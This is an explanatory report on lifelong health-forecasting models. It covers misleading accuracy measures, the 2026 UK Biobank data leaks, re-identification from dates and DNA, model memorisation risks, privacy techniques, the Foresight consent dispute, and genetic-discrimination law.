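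In an invented example where everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 30 of 100 with fast-growing ones survive six months, and the model's AUC is 0.65. Under the new policy, only 15 of the second group survive, so 15 more people die. The AUC nevertheless rises to 0.74, because survival now differs more between the two groups.

A change in AUC is hard to interpret unless we know which patients doctors treated before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what such a change implies in a simplified setting, where a single yes-or-no trait divides the patients, and doctors had previously treated either all of them or none.

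| Whom doctors treat after the model arrives | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| People at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| People with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| People with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

A preventive warning system usually belongs in the first row, so a falling AUC could be good news. The researchers also proved that, in this setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has made no difference to patients, because either doctors' decisions stayed the same or the treatment had no effect on the people concerned. The researchers recommend judging models by patients' outcomes, ideally in a trial that gives the forecasts to only some caregivers, chosen at random.

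Retraining can strengthen a self-fulfilling forecast. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients with lung failure. The hospital reserves its artificial lung machines for patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients die, and the next version of the model predicts a 0% chance for such patients. Later improvements in the machines might have saved some of them, but the hospital would have no evidence of this because it never used the machines on them.

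Doctors' own forecasts can have the same effect. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, examine patients in a coma whose doctors expect a poor outcome and withdraw life support. The patient's death seems to confirm the forecast, so nobody discovers the cases in which it was wrong. A lifelong warning system could create a milder version of this problem. If people forecast to be at low risk get fewer tests, doctors will find less disease in them, and the forecasts will look correct.

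### Checking a lifetime forecast

A baby sequenced in 2026 will turn 60 in 2086, and nobody can fully check a forecast for that age before then. The oldest children in England's Generation Study are two, and those in New York's GUARDIAN study are four. Most models have been followed for far less time than a lifetime forecast covers. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, found that few studies followed a model's accuracy for more than 12 months, and the longest follow-up it mentions is five years.

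Researchers can build a lifetime forecast now by joining short ones from people of different ages. Suppose the chance of a disease is 2% in a person's fifties, 5% in their sixties and 10% in their seventies. The chance of getting it by 80 is:

1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90) = 16%

Suppose a model combines short forecasts to give a newborn baby a 10% lifetime chance of a disease. That figure comes from people born around 1950, who grew up with different food, more smoking and fewer medicines than today's babies will have. If the disease becomes 1% less common each year, the baby's true chance is about 5%. The lifetime figure could therefore be nearly double the true chance even if each short forecast passed every test available today.

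Old data can't show whether a model's 60-year forecasts will hold for people born today. Researchers could sequence DNA from the stored blood of people who are now 60 and check whether a model would have forecast their illnesses, but this would test it only on that generation's lives. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every model has an expiry date, usually an unstated one. Developers will have replaced a 2026 model many times before 2086, so its forecasts can be checked then only if someone has kept them with the date and the model version.

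Prevention makes accuracy even harder to check, because someone who was warned and is healthy at 60 may have been at low risk all along or may have stayed well because of the warning. Only a comparison group that received no warnings could separate these explanations, and withholding useful warnings for that long would be hard to justify. The wait is much shorter for treatable childhood diseases, because most babies who carry a harmful variant and will fall ill early should show signs within a few years.

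## How records and genomes leak

Checking forecasts decades later requires keeping records and genomes for that long, and building better models requires giving more researchers access to them. UK Biobank, whose data trained Delphi-2M, let more than 20,000 scientists use its participants' records. In March and April 2026 it became clear that some of those records had leaked, first by mistake and then by being put up for sale. The data got out through researchers' own access, not through a hack of UK Biobank.

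### Records posted by mistake

Journals often require researchers to publish the code behind their results, and many researchers put it on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Some uploaded UK Biobank data along with it. On 14 March 2026 the Guardian reported dozens of such cases. One file held millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 people, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026).

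The files were de-identified, meaning they had no names, addresses, NHS numbers or exact birth dates. To test how well this protected people, a Guardian reporter searched for the record of a UK Biobank volunteer, with the volunteer's consent. The reporter used the volunteer's month and year of birth and the details of one major operation to find their hospital diagnoses.

By late April, UK Biobank had sent GitHub 110 copyright notices to get files removed from 197 code repositories (project folders) belonging to 170 developers. Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at the University of Oxford, published this count on Hacker News under the username Cynddl, in *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*. About a quarter of the files were genetic. Rocher said UK Biobank used these notices only as a last resort, against GitHub users whom it could not identify and who had probably never had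 permission to hold the data. If so, the count leaves out files that known researchers removed when asked, and many of the files it includes had already spread beyond approved projects.

Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, replied that the files contained no personally identifying information and that in 14 years there was no evidence of any participant being "unwillingly identified". UK Biobank first found such a file in 2022. By March 2026 it had introduced compulsory training, a tool for researchers to check their code, and automated searches of code-sharing sites. Its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* also threatens permanent bans and legal action.

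The lack of known victims is weak evidence of safety, because UK Biobank would have no record of someone downloading a public file and looking up a colleague in it. The Guardian's test is still valid even though the volunteer consented, since the same search would work for anyone who knew the same facts. Rocher and Morley note in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that removing names is not the legal test in Britain. The data protection regulator's guidance treats data as personal if someone could trace it to an individual using public sources and ordinary investigative methods.

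### Why a few facts are enough

UK Biobank's 500,000 participants were born over about 35 years. Birth year, birth month and sex divide them into 35 × 12 × 2 = 840 groups of about 600 people. If one person in 50 had a certain operation in the past 20 years, a participant who had it would share their group with about 12 others who did. Since 20 years contain 240 months, the chance that any of those 12 had it in the same month as the participant is only about 5%.

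The person searching also needs to know that their target joined UK Biobank, because otherwise a matching record could belong to a stranger with the same birth month and operation. A national record covers everyone, so it would remove this doubt. England has about 58 million people born over roughly 90 years, so about 27,000 people would share the target's sex and month and year of birth. On average, two others in that group would have had the same operation in the same month. A second dated event, such as a broken wrist, would nearly always single out one person. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) estimated that 15 ordinary characteristics would identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

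Blurring the dates makes people harder to identify. If the records gave only the years of birth and of the operation, about seven other UK Biobank participants would match a given person, instead of almost none. But models such as Delphi-2M rely on exact ages, so blurring would make their forecasts worse.

### Half a million people for sale

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. In an inquiry published in June, UK Biobank (2026) reported that its staff had found more than 160 listings that mentioned it, most of them offering either help with analysis or statistics that were already public. Three appeared to offer participants' records, and one of these described data on all 500,000 people. *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (Times Higher Education,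 2026) reports that a minister told the Commons the data could include month and year of birth, socioeconomic status, habits and measurements from biological samples.

UK Biobank traced one listing to a postgraduate student at the Second Xiangya Hospital, who had used a colleague's login, and another to a temporary employee at Tongji Hospital, who had used a registered researcher's account. The third was still unexplained in June. Its screenshot came from one hospital's project, but the dataset came from a different project in Shanghai.

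The sellers had exploited a gap in UK Biobank's online research platform. Since 2024, UK Biobank had required nearly all researchers to work on the platform, which blocked downloads of the original data files. Researchers could still download their own results without any check on their contents. UK Biobank believes that the sellers altered tables of participants' data and exported them as if they were results.

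UK Biobank also believes that nobody bought the data, but this is hard to confirm because Xianyu only advertises goods and sellers deliver files through other channels. A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained an extract from one seller, which shows that the seller could deliver. The inquiry acknowledged that it could not verify the accounts it relied on from the Chinese institutions. medConfidential, a British medical privacy campaign group, called the inquiry "neither comprehensive nor forensic" in *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*.

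UK Biobank closed the platform to all researchers on 23 April and banned the institutions involved. It wrote to about 425,000 participants, and 158 had confirmed their withdrawal by 22 May. The inquiry found that participants were angriest about hearing the news from the media first.

At first, UK Biobank planned to limit the size of exported files and monitor exports daily, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* (2026). A size limit alone would have stopped little, because diagnosis records take up so little space. If a diagnosis code and its date take eight bytes, ten diagnoses for each of 500,000 people fit into 40 megabytes, about the size of ten phone photos.

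UK Biobank then decided to keep the platform closed until it had better controls. In *UKB-RAP* (2026), Collins announced that it would reopen in phases from September, with no downloads at first, a small manual checking service later in the year and automated checks by early 2027. The platform did not reopen in September. On 22 October, Collins said that an outside security company had approved the platform and that UK Biobank was waiting for permission from the government and the bodies that control national health data, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源* (2026). The University of Manchester's notice for a users' meeting on 16 December, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), describes the data as reopening in stages.

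None of this retrieves the copies that researchers already hold. Between 2012 and 2024, more than 4,000 projects downloaded participants' data. By June 2026 about 700 institutions had not confirmed deleting their copies, and some projects may keep theirs until April 2027. Collins will restore access only to institutions that have confirmed deletion, which gives a reason to comply only to researchers who still need the data.

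### Leaks of named records

Research copies of patient records can leave out names, but doctors need records that identify the patient. NHS trusts have investigated 2,914 breaches of patient data since 2021 and referred 409 of them to the regulator, according to International Business Times UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed as Only 400 of Almost 3,000 Cases* (2026). The law requires trusts to report a breach only when it is likely to put people at risk, so the low share of referrals doesn't necessarily mean that trusts are concealing breaches. But trusts monitor access to records in different ways, so some breaches probably go unnoticed. England's single patient record would let staff in more places open each file, which makes it more important to log every viewing and check the logs.

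Criminals can take far more records at once. In February 2024, attackers used a stolen login to enter the systems of Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments. The entry point did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. The company's owner later estimated that the attack affected about 190 million people.

### What is different about DNA

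A person can change a stolen password but not a stolen genome, and later discoveries about variants can make the stolen copy more revealing.

A few dozen DNA variants can be enough to identify someone. Where two versions of a variant are equally common, two unrelated people have the same result 37.5% of the time. If 30 such variants are inherited independently, the chance that two unrelated people match at every one is 0.375³⁰, or about one in six trillion. Even the 130 variants behind the BARCODE1 prostate score could therefore identify almost anyone, if the searcher has another DNA result with that person's name on it.

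UK Biobank's inquiry considered this risk relatively small, because the searcher would need that second, named sample. But a relative's sample can be enough. In 2018, American police uploaded a DNA profile from old crime scenes to GEDmatch, a website where people look for relatives by sharing their genetic results. They found distant cousins of the unknown man, built family trees and identified the murderer known as the Golden State Killer. Erlich and colleagues (2018) calculated that about 60% of Americans of European descent would have a third cousin or closer relative in a database of 1.28 million people. They estimated that a database covering 2% of a population would include such a relative for nearly everyone in that population.

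Tracing a person this way takes a skilled genealogist and a file with hundreds of thousands of variants. UK Biobank has never allowed downloads of its whole genomes, but it allowed downloads of other genetic data until 2024.

A leaked genome also reveals information about relatives who never agreed to a test. If Mina's file showed that she had inherited a harmful variant from one parent, each of her siblings and children would have a 50% chance of carrying it.

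In the 2023 breach at 23andMe, an American company that sells DNA tests, attackers reached many customers' data through the accounts of their genetic relatives. The attackers tried passwords stolen from other websites and got into about 14,000 accounts. Many customers had turned on a feature that shows them their genetic relatives, so each account could reveal details of many other people. Nearly 7 million customers were affected, about 500 for every account opened. Xtalks' *500,000 UK Biobank Records Leaked and Listed for Sale on Alibaba* (2026) reports that Canadian and British regulators found gaps in the company's login security, monitoring and access controls. Most of the stolen information was profile details, such as names, ancestry and family connections, rather than raw DNA data, but lists of customers with Ashkenazi Jewish and Chinese ancestry appeared online.

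In March 2025, 23andMe filed for bankruptcy, which meant the genetic data of about 15 million customers could be sold with the company. The drug company Regeneron offered $256 million. A non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, then won with $305 million and promised to keep the existing privacy rules. By June, about 1.9 million customers had asked for their data to be deleted. A lifelong record has to outlast many of the companies that store or analyse it, so a health service needs contracts that specify what happens to the data when a supplier fails.

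### What a trained model can reveal

A forecasting model can retain parts of its training records, even though it stores no list of them. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to make predictions, to fit what happened to the patients in the data. The model learns what thousands of patients with similar histories have in common, but if only one patient has a certain combination of diseases, it may learn that patient's history as if it were a general rule, which researchers call memorisation.

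An attacker could use memorisation to find out whether a person's record was in the training data. Models usually predict the histories they trained on a little better than new ones, so an unusually good prediction suggests that the person was included. If all the records came from an HIV clinic, for example, membership alone would reveal the diagnosis.

An attacker could also try to learn something new about a person. Suppose someone enters a man's first five diagnoses, with exact ages, and the model gives him a 60% chance of an HIV diagnosis within a year. If the usual rate among men with similar histories is 0.1%, the model has probably memorised his record. A high predicted risk of lung disease for a heavy smoker reveals nothing from his file, because the model could have learned the link from other smokers.

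Language models memorise some of their training data. Carlini and colleagues (2021) generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, whose design Delphi-2M adapts, and selected 1,800 samples that looked memorised. More than 600 were copied from the training data, and some of these included people's names and contact details.

Delphi-2M has only about five adjustable numbers for each person in its training data, while the version of RAVEN with 144 million has about 160 per patient. Delphi-2M therefore has much less room to memorize patients' histories. These ratios don't measure leakage, though, and even a small model could retain a few very unusual histories.

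Only a few published studies have tested models trained on medical records for memorisation. Shmatko and colleagues had Delphi-2M generate invented medical histories from birth, and found that these were no more similar to the training records than the real records of people held out of training were. This is reassuring about the typical case, but it is weaker evidence about an attacker who enters facts about a particular person instead of letting the model generate histories freely.

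*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni et al., 2025) tested that kind of attack on a publicly available model trained on hospital records. The more an attacker already knew about a patient, the more the model could reveal. The researchers argue that a leak matters little if the attacker needs a dozen dated test results to cause it, because anyone who has those already has much of the patient's record. The risk is greater for patients with rare conditions.

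Foresight, a model trained on the de-identified NHS records of about 57 million people in England, had not undergone such a test when its developers announced it in May 2025, although they kept it inside the secure system that held the data. (The next section covers the dispute over their permission to use the records.) UK Biobank's inquiry judged, without a test, that there was a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on Biobank records to reproduce them, and it called for a faster review of the question.

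The danger depends heavily on who can use the model. A GP's software that shows one risk figure for the patient in the room reveals little that an attacker could use. If developers publish the whole model, anyone can query it millions of times without being noticed.

### Secure data environments and output checks

In a secure data environment such as Abu Dhabi's, researchers never hold a copy of the data, so they can't post it on GitHub by accident. UK Biobank kept its data on a controlled platform but lacked checks on what researchers took out, which let the data escape. Vetting individuals also fails when someone else uses their login. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, use the UK Biobank case to argue that oversight must continue after a project is approved, with someone accountable for what happens to the data.

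Controlled systems can make research slower and narrower. When UK Biobank moved researchers to its platform in 2024, scientists who study medical images objected that it lacked the tools they needed, and UK Biobank allowed some exemptions. About 200 institutions had an exemption in June 2026. Closing a shared platform can also stop everyone's work at once. The closure in April cut off more than 28,000 researchers and ended analyses that were already running, and some students missed thesis deadlines.

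Ordinary statistics can reveal a person's data, so output checks have to catch more than copied records. Suppose one table reports that 12 people in a village study have HIV, and another reports 11 after leaving out the only participant aged over 90. Anyone who can identify that participant can work out that they have HIV. UK Biobank tells researchers to leave out very small numbers and to round published counts to the nearest multiple of five or a larger number. Rounding to the nearest five would turn both 12 and 11 into 10.

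UK Biobank estimated that checking every output by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it is buying an automated system that uses AI to decide which files are safe. Under the inquiry's timetable, the system was due to start working between April and June 2027, later than the date Collins has since given. Until the checks are in place, researchers will not get the GP records that the government cleared for use in February 2026.

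Trained models are the hardest output to check, because a reviewer can't tell from a model's millions of numbers whether they encode a patient's history. Foresight's developers avoided this problem by keeping their model inside the secure environment, but a model used to warn patients must eventually run in clinics.

### Federated training

Federated training lets hospitals build a model together without pooling their records. A central server sends the same starting model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own patients' records and returns the adjusted model. The server averages these into a new model, giving more weight to hospitals with more patients, and the cycle repeats.

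Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, tested federated training on 122,251 intensive care stays from three American health systems. The federated models came close to the accuracy of models trained on pooled records, mostly within five to ten cycles. But cooperating brought little benefit, since even pooling all the data raised the average AUC only from 0.810, for models that each health system trained on its own patients, to 0.816. The shared models helped most where a hospital had little data, and local models became competitive after about 3,000 training examples.

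Federated training would prevent the kind of leak that UK Biobank suffered, because no outside researcher receives the records. The final model can still memorise patient data, since it has learned from every patient. The model updates that hospitals exchange can also reveal training data. Zhu and colleagues (2019) reconstructed training images from such updates, although averaging over many patients and training steps makes this harder.

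### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on what any result can reveal about one person. It works by adding random noise to the analysis. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. An analysis M is differentially private if, for every possible set of results S:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

Any result must be almost as likely without a given person's record as with it. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure.

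Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that a man's record is in a dataset, and δ is small enough to ignore. If ε is 1, no result can raise that estimate above 23%. If ε is 8, a value that researchers often accept when training large models, the limit is 99.7%. Real attacks usually learn much less than the limit allows, so a model with a high ε may still be safe in practice, but the mathematical guarantee is too weak to prove it.

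Strong privacy protection reduces accuracy, especially for rare diseases. With ε at 0.1, the standard method changes a count by about 10 on average, which hardly matters for a count of 5,000 but makes a count of 12 useless. When training a model, software limits how much each patient can change it and then adds noise, so the model still learns common patterns but learns rare ones less well. A lifelong warning system is supposed to catch diseases that a GP would not think of, and many of those are rare.

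The guarantee of differential privacy is weaker still for genomes, because it covers one record at a time and relatives share DNA. For a family of four, an ε of 1 becomes 4, so the factor e^ε rises from 2.7 to 55. UK Biobank's inquiry includes differential privacy among the measures it proposes that outside researchers study.

### Synthetic patients

Another option is to train models on the records of invented patients. Shmatko and colleagues used Delphi-2M to generate complete medical histories and then trained a second model only on these. On real people's records, the second model had an average AUC of 0.74, compared with about 0.76 for the original. Other researchers could therefore build a fairly good model without seeing a real record.

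The invented patients reflect only what Delphi-2M learned, including its mistakes, such as linking any hospital entry to a higher risk of septicaemia. They have no blood tests or prescriptions, so a researcher could not use them to find a new drug's side effects.

Synthetic data can also leak real records. If the model that generates it has memorised a rare patient's history, it may reproduce that history as an invented patient's, and comparing the averages of the real and synthetic data could miss a single copy. Training the model with differential privacy would limit this risk, but the invented patients would then be least realistic for rare diseases.

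## Consent and permitted uses of the data

Researchers can keep records in a secure system and still use them for purposes that patients and doctors never agreed to. GPs complained that this happened with Foresight, a model trained on the NHS records of about 57 million people in England.

### How Foresight came to be paused

Like Delphi-2M, Foresight learns from past medical events to predict the next one. Researchers at University College London (UCL) and King's College London built it inside NHS England's secure data environment. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that the training data covered over 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, while *Foresight-SDE*, a poster by the developers, gives 51 million patients and 13 billion events.

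Some of these data came from GP records that NHS England began copying in 2020 to deal with the Covid-19 pandemic. NHS England could use them only for Covid-related purposes. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charity that helps scientists get access to health data, had an agreement for a group of universities to study how Covid affected people with other illnesses. Foresight was one of more than 100 projects under that agreement.

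The team announced the model in May 2025. A joint committee of the Royal College of General Practitioners and the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, said nobody had told it about this use of GP data. It asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). The project was still paused more than a year later.

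### Whether it was Covid research

The researchers argued that a model needs data on everyone to make fair forecasts for minority groups and people with rare diseases. According to the British Heart Foundation's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, members of the public helped to approve the project, the data and the model stayed under NHS control, and the model was restricted to Covid-related research. NHS England added that a panel of GPs, the Profession Advisory Group, had reviewed the data sharing agreement.

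The GPs were concerned about how the data was being used, and did not allege a leak. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the Royal College of GPs, wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope", as Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns* reports. GPs are the data controllers of their patients' records, so they are legally responsible for how those records are used.

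NHS England's defence is weaker than it sounds, because the GP panel seems to have reviewed only a general agreement about Covid research. The panel discussed the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, according to minutes in NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), but work on Foresight began only in 2023. There is no sign that the panel considered training an AI model on the data. NHS England told its data advisers that this use was "novel", according to its *AGD minutes 15th May 2025* (2025).

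The developers also stretched the Covid-only limit in their statements. One of them, Dr Tomlinson, told The Independent that they were testing whether the model could predict hospital admission, death and the onset of over 1,000 conditions. Developers listed preventive care and simulated clinical trials among the model's possible uses in their slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), and noted in a footnote that the data were available only for Covid research. The developers could reply that Covid raises the risk of many diseases, so a model of its effects has to predict those diseases.

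In June 2025, the Advisory Group for Data, which advises NHS England on data requests, applied a stricter test to eight other projects under the same agreement. It supported four but not the others, mostly because Covid was not central enough to them. One of the projects it did not support would have simulated how doctors detect and manage disease of the aorta, the body's main artery. The group never assessed Foresight, which would probably have struggled to pass because it was meant to forecast almost any illness.

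### What the reviews settled

No full report of the investigations appears to be public. NHS England updated its advisers in a confidential session (NHS England's *AGD minutes 7th August 2025* (2025)). The regulator, the ICO, withheld part of the information when someone requested its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight (ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025)).

The most detailed account comes from a hostile source, the privacy campaign group medConfidential, which had sent the ICO a long complaint. *The Adolescent Health Study*, by medConfidential, says the ICO decided that NHS England was the data controller and HDR UK was not, which ended the complaint against HDR UK. It also says the ICO accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a Covid project. However, the June 2025 minutes name 16 universities as data controllers for the agreement, and neither NHS England nor HDR UK is among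 them. Patients who wanted to object would have had trouble working out whom to write to.

In August 2026 the team published a preprint, which has not yet been peer reviewed. According to the preprint, they had trained several versions of the model and run first tests on Covid-related outcomes before losing access. It contains no results because the team had not yet asked NHS England to check any for release. Foresight was trained on data from about 140 times as many people as Delphi-2M, but nobody outside the secure environment can tell whether this improved its forecasts.

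medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) seizes on the missing results. It argues that the team must either produce checked results, admit that the 2025 publicity had no basis, or admit to sharing results without the required checks. This is partly unfair, because most of the publicity described what the model might do one day. But NHS England's case study went further, stating that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits" while it was still in development, and two cabinet ministers praised the project. The group is on firmer ground in asking why HDR UK never put Foresight through the normal approval process, which could have settled whether it was Covid research.

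medConfidential also disputes the word "de-identified". Its 2025 complaint, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), points out that the records kept the exact dates of medical events, so a mother could be found from the dates on which she gave birth. The Guardian's reporter found a UK Biobank volunteer's record in much the same way, and the complaint argues that such records are still personal data.

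### Consent, opt-out or neither

Under individual consent, researchers use only the records of people who have agreed. This respects people's choices best but leaves most people out. Suppose a disease affects 1,000 people in a country of 10 million. If 5% agree, as did about 5% of those invited to join UK Biobank, a model can learn from about 50 patients. If a fifth agree, the share of adults Estonia's biobank has recruited, it can learn from about 200. Volunteers also tend to be healthier and better off than other people.

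Under an opt-out, researchers use everyone's records except those of people who object. If 5% object, roughly the rate in England, the model can be trained on the records of 950 of every 1,000 patients. But people who don't object may simply never have heard of the project. An opt-out gives people a real choice only if they know how their records will be used, can object easily, and have their objections respected.

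England's opt-outs often don't keep a patient's data out of research. Patients can ask their GP practice not to share their records for research and planning, and NHS England left those who had done so out of its Covid collection of GP records. A separate national opt-out covers only confidential information that could identify the patient. NHS England doesn't usually apply it to de-identified data, and didn't apply it to the Covid collection. Someone who had registered a national opt-out could therefore still be one of the 57 million people in Foresight's data.

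Third, a law can permit a use without patients' consent. In England, section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 lets the health secretary or the Health Research Authority approve the use of identifiable records for medical purposes when getting consent is impractical. An independent committee advises on each request. During the pandemic, ministers used emergency powers to require GPs to hand over data. These powers provide nearly complete data quickly, but patients have no say and must rely on officials to keep to the stated purpose.

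A lifelong warning system needs permission for two uses of a patient's record. When a GP's software runs a model on Mina's record to warn her, that is part of her care, and English doctors can normally assume she agrees. A developer who trains a model on her record to help other patients is making secondary use of it and needs one of the permissions above.

### England, the European Union and the United States

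England's Health Bill would create the single patient record without adding a new legal gateway for secondary use, so researchers who wanted to train a model on the record would still need consent, section 251 support or properly de-identified data. Patients would keep their existing protections, but the bill would not resolve the confusion about opt-outs and de-identified records that Foresight exposed.

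The European Health Data Space regulation, which took effect in March 2025, creates a single set of rules for the European Union. Most of its rules on secondary use of health data apply from March 2029, and those for genomic data follow in 2031. Hospitals and other holders of health data will have to make them available for approved purposes, which include training and testing AI. Applicants will need a permit from a national authority and will have to work in a secure environment. Everyone can opt out without giving a reason, though countries may override this for some important public purposes.

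The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to doctors, hospitals, health insurers and the companies that work for them. Research with identifiable records needs the patient's permission or a waiver from a review board. HIPAA does not apply to de-identified data, so a hospital can sell them to an AI company without telling patients. One accepted method of de-identification removes 18 kinds of identifier, including all dates more exact than a year, which would ruin the data for a model like Delphi-2M. A second method can keep exact dates if an expert certifies that the risk of re-identification is very small.

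| | England | European Union (from 2029) | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research without individual consent | Section 251 support, or de-identified data | Permit from a national authority | Waiver from a review board, or de-identified data |
| Right to opt out | Yes, but rarely for de-identified data | Yes, with national exceptions | No national right |
| Use in insurance or job decisions | Depends on other laws and codes | Banned for data obtained this way | Depends on other laws |

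HIPAA also usually doesn't cover records that American patients copy into consumer apps. A copy in a chatbot such as ChatGPT Health, for example, is generally covered by the company's privacy policy, consumer law and some state laws instead.

### Who should control GP records

GP practices in England decide whether to share their patients' records for most research. According to medConfidential's complaint, Wes Streeting, then health secretary, said in 2025 that he wanted to make these decisions himself. The single patient record would also move much of what GPs hold into a national file.

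Supporters of the change can point to UK Biobank, whose volunteers agreed between 2006 and 2010 that researchers could use their health records. Yet for more than a decade scientists could see GP data for fewer than half of them. England has over 6,000 practices, and few have the time or expertise to judge a research proposal. A government-commissioned review in 2024 called a central system for access to GP data the country's "highest data priority".

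GPs' control over data gives them bargaining power. In a dispute over GPs' 2026 contract, the BMA told practices to stop honouring voluntary agreements to share data for secondary uses, partly to show the government how much it relied on GP data. Patients who wanted their records used for research had no say in this decision.

The main argument against the change is that ministers can alter the purpose after the data have been collected, and the Covid collection is an example. In November 2025 the government was planning a direction called "GP Data for Consented Research" that would open the pandemic data to other research despite doctors' concerns, according to a Digital Health report reposted in MediFormatica's *joint GP IT committee*. medConfidential says a 2026 direction has now authorised this. The direction is narrower than medConfidential's talk of a torn-up promise suggests, because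 it is meant for people who have joined studies such as UK Biobank. It would not obviously help Foresight, whose patients never consented. But ministers still changed a condition on which GPs handed over the records of almost the whole country.

*Rapid Response*, a briefing by the health workers' campaign group Medact, gives a second example. The government first said that GP data would not enter the Federated Data Platform, an NHS system supplied by the American company Palantir, but regional health boards have since begun transferring it there.

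The government is merging NHS England into the health department. In June 2025 the Advisory Group for Data warned that records the department could not link to named people might become identifiable after the merger. If one organisation holds both the coded records and the key to the codes, their separation depends on its internal rules.

The GPs' own check failed in the Foresight case because their representatives learned about the project only after the model existed. The Advisory Group for Data only gives advice. An independent body with the power to refuse uses of the data could protect patients better than 6,000 separate practices or a minister, if it reviewed every new use and published its decisions.

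### Deciding for a newborn

Mina's parents agreed to have her genome sequenced when she was a few days old. Parents routinely make medical decisions for babies, and testing for a treatable childhood disease is easy to justify because waiting until the child can decide would defeat the test's purpose. That reasoning doesn't apply to a disease that begins at 50, because Mina could decide for herself at 18 whether to find out, and telling her parents earlier would take that choice away from her. England's Generation Study therefore looks only for conditions that appear in early childhood.

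Leaving out adult diseases can deprive relatives of information about their own risks. BabySeq, an American trial of newborn sequencing, planned to report only childhood conditions. Its researchers then found a variant in one baby's BRCA2 gene that greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer in adults. One of the parents had probably passed it on and might need screening, so the researchers obtained permission to tell the family.

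Sequencing every newborn would raise this problem every day. About one person in 250 carries a harmful variant in BRCA1 or BRCA2, and England has about 570,000 births a year, so roughly 2,300 babies a year would carry one. About half would have inherited it from their mothers. If the programme did not disclose these results, it would be withholding information that could lead to cancer screening for more than 1,000 mothers a year. Offering parents their own test would help them without using the baby's result.

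Some people don't want to know their risk of disease. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, which the United Kingdom has not signed, protects a person's wish not to be told about their own health. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disease with no cure, decline the test. An automated system can accidentally override this wish if it asks only carriers whether they want to hear about an adult-onset disease, because being asked reveals that they are carriers. It has to ask everybody in advance, disease by disease or in broad groups, and then withhold the results from those who decline, even when a new discovery changes their risk.

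The Generation Study plans to ask children at 16 whether it may keep their data. In a national programme, more than 1,500 teenagers in England would reach that age every day. Someone who says no can have their genome deleted from the database, but researchers will already have used it for 16 years. Published results will stay published, and a model trained on the genome will keep what it learned unless its developers retrain it. Parents should hear about these limits before they agree, because "you can withdraw at any time" sounds as if withdrawal reverses all earlier uses of the data.

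### Insurers and employers

The main American protection, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) of 2008, bars health insurers from using genetic information to refuse cover or set prices, and bars employers from using it to hire, fire or promote. Genetic information includes family history as well as DNA tests. In 2015 a jury awarded $2.2 million under the act to two warehouse workers whose employer had demanded cheek swabs to find out who was leaving faeces on the premises.

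GINA does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, and it exempts employers with fewer than 15 staff. It protects people from discrimination based on their genetic risks, but not on illnesses they already have. People who are already ill must rely on other laws, such as the ban on health insurers charging sick people more. If Mina lived in the United States, her father's diabetes would count as genetic information under GINA, but her own diabetes in pregnancy would not. In most states a life insurer could ask about both.

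Some governments have restricted insurers' use of genetic test results or plan to do so. In 2020, Florida banned life, disability and long-term care insurers from using them. In 2017, Canada made it a crime to require someone to take a genetic test or disclose the results of one as a condition of a contract, and its Supreme Court upheld the law in 2020. In 2024, Australia's government announced that it would stop life insurers from using predictive genetic results against customers.

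Britain relies on a voluntary code between the government and the insurance industry. Insurers that follow it don't ask for the results of predictive genetic tests, except for Huntington's disease when someone applies for more than £500,000 of life cover. British equality law doesn't list genetic risk as a protected characteristic, so a healthy person rejected for a job because of a genetic variant would need another legal argument.

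These rules predate forecasting models. A life insurer in Britain can ask, with the customer's permission, for a report from their GP. If the file contains a 22% risk of diabetes calculated from diagnoses alone, that figure is not a genetic test result, and the code does not clearly cover it. It is unclear whether the figure would count as genetic if the model also used a polygenic score. Governments could avoid this problem by protecting all forecasts of future illness, regardless of the data used to make them.

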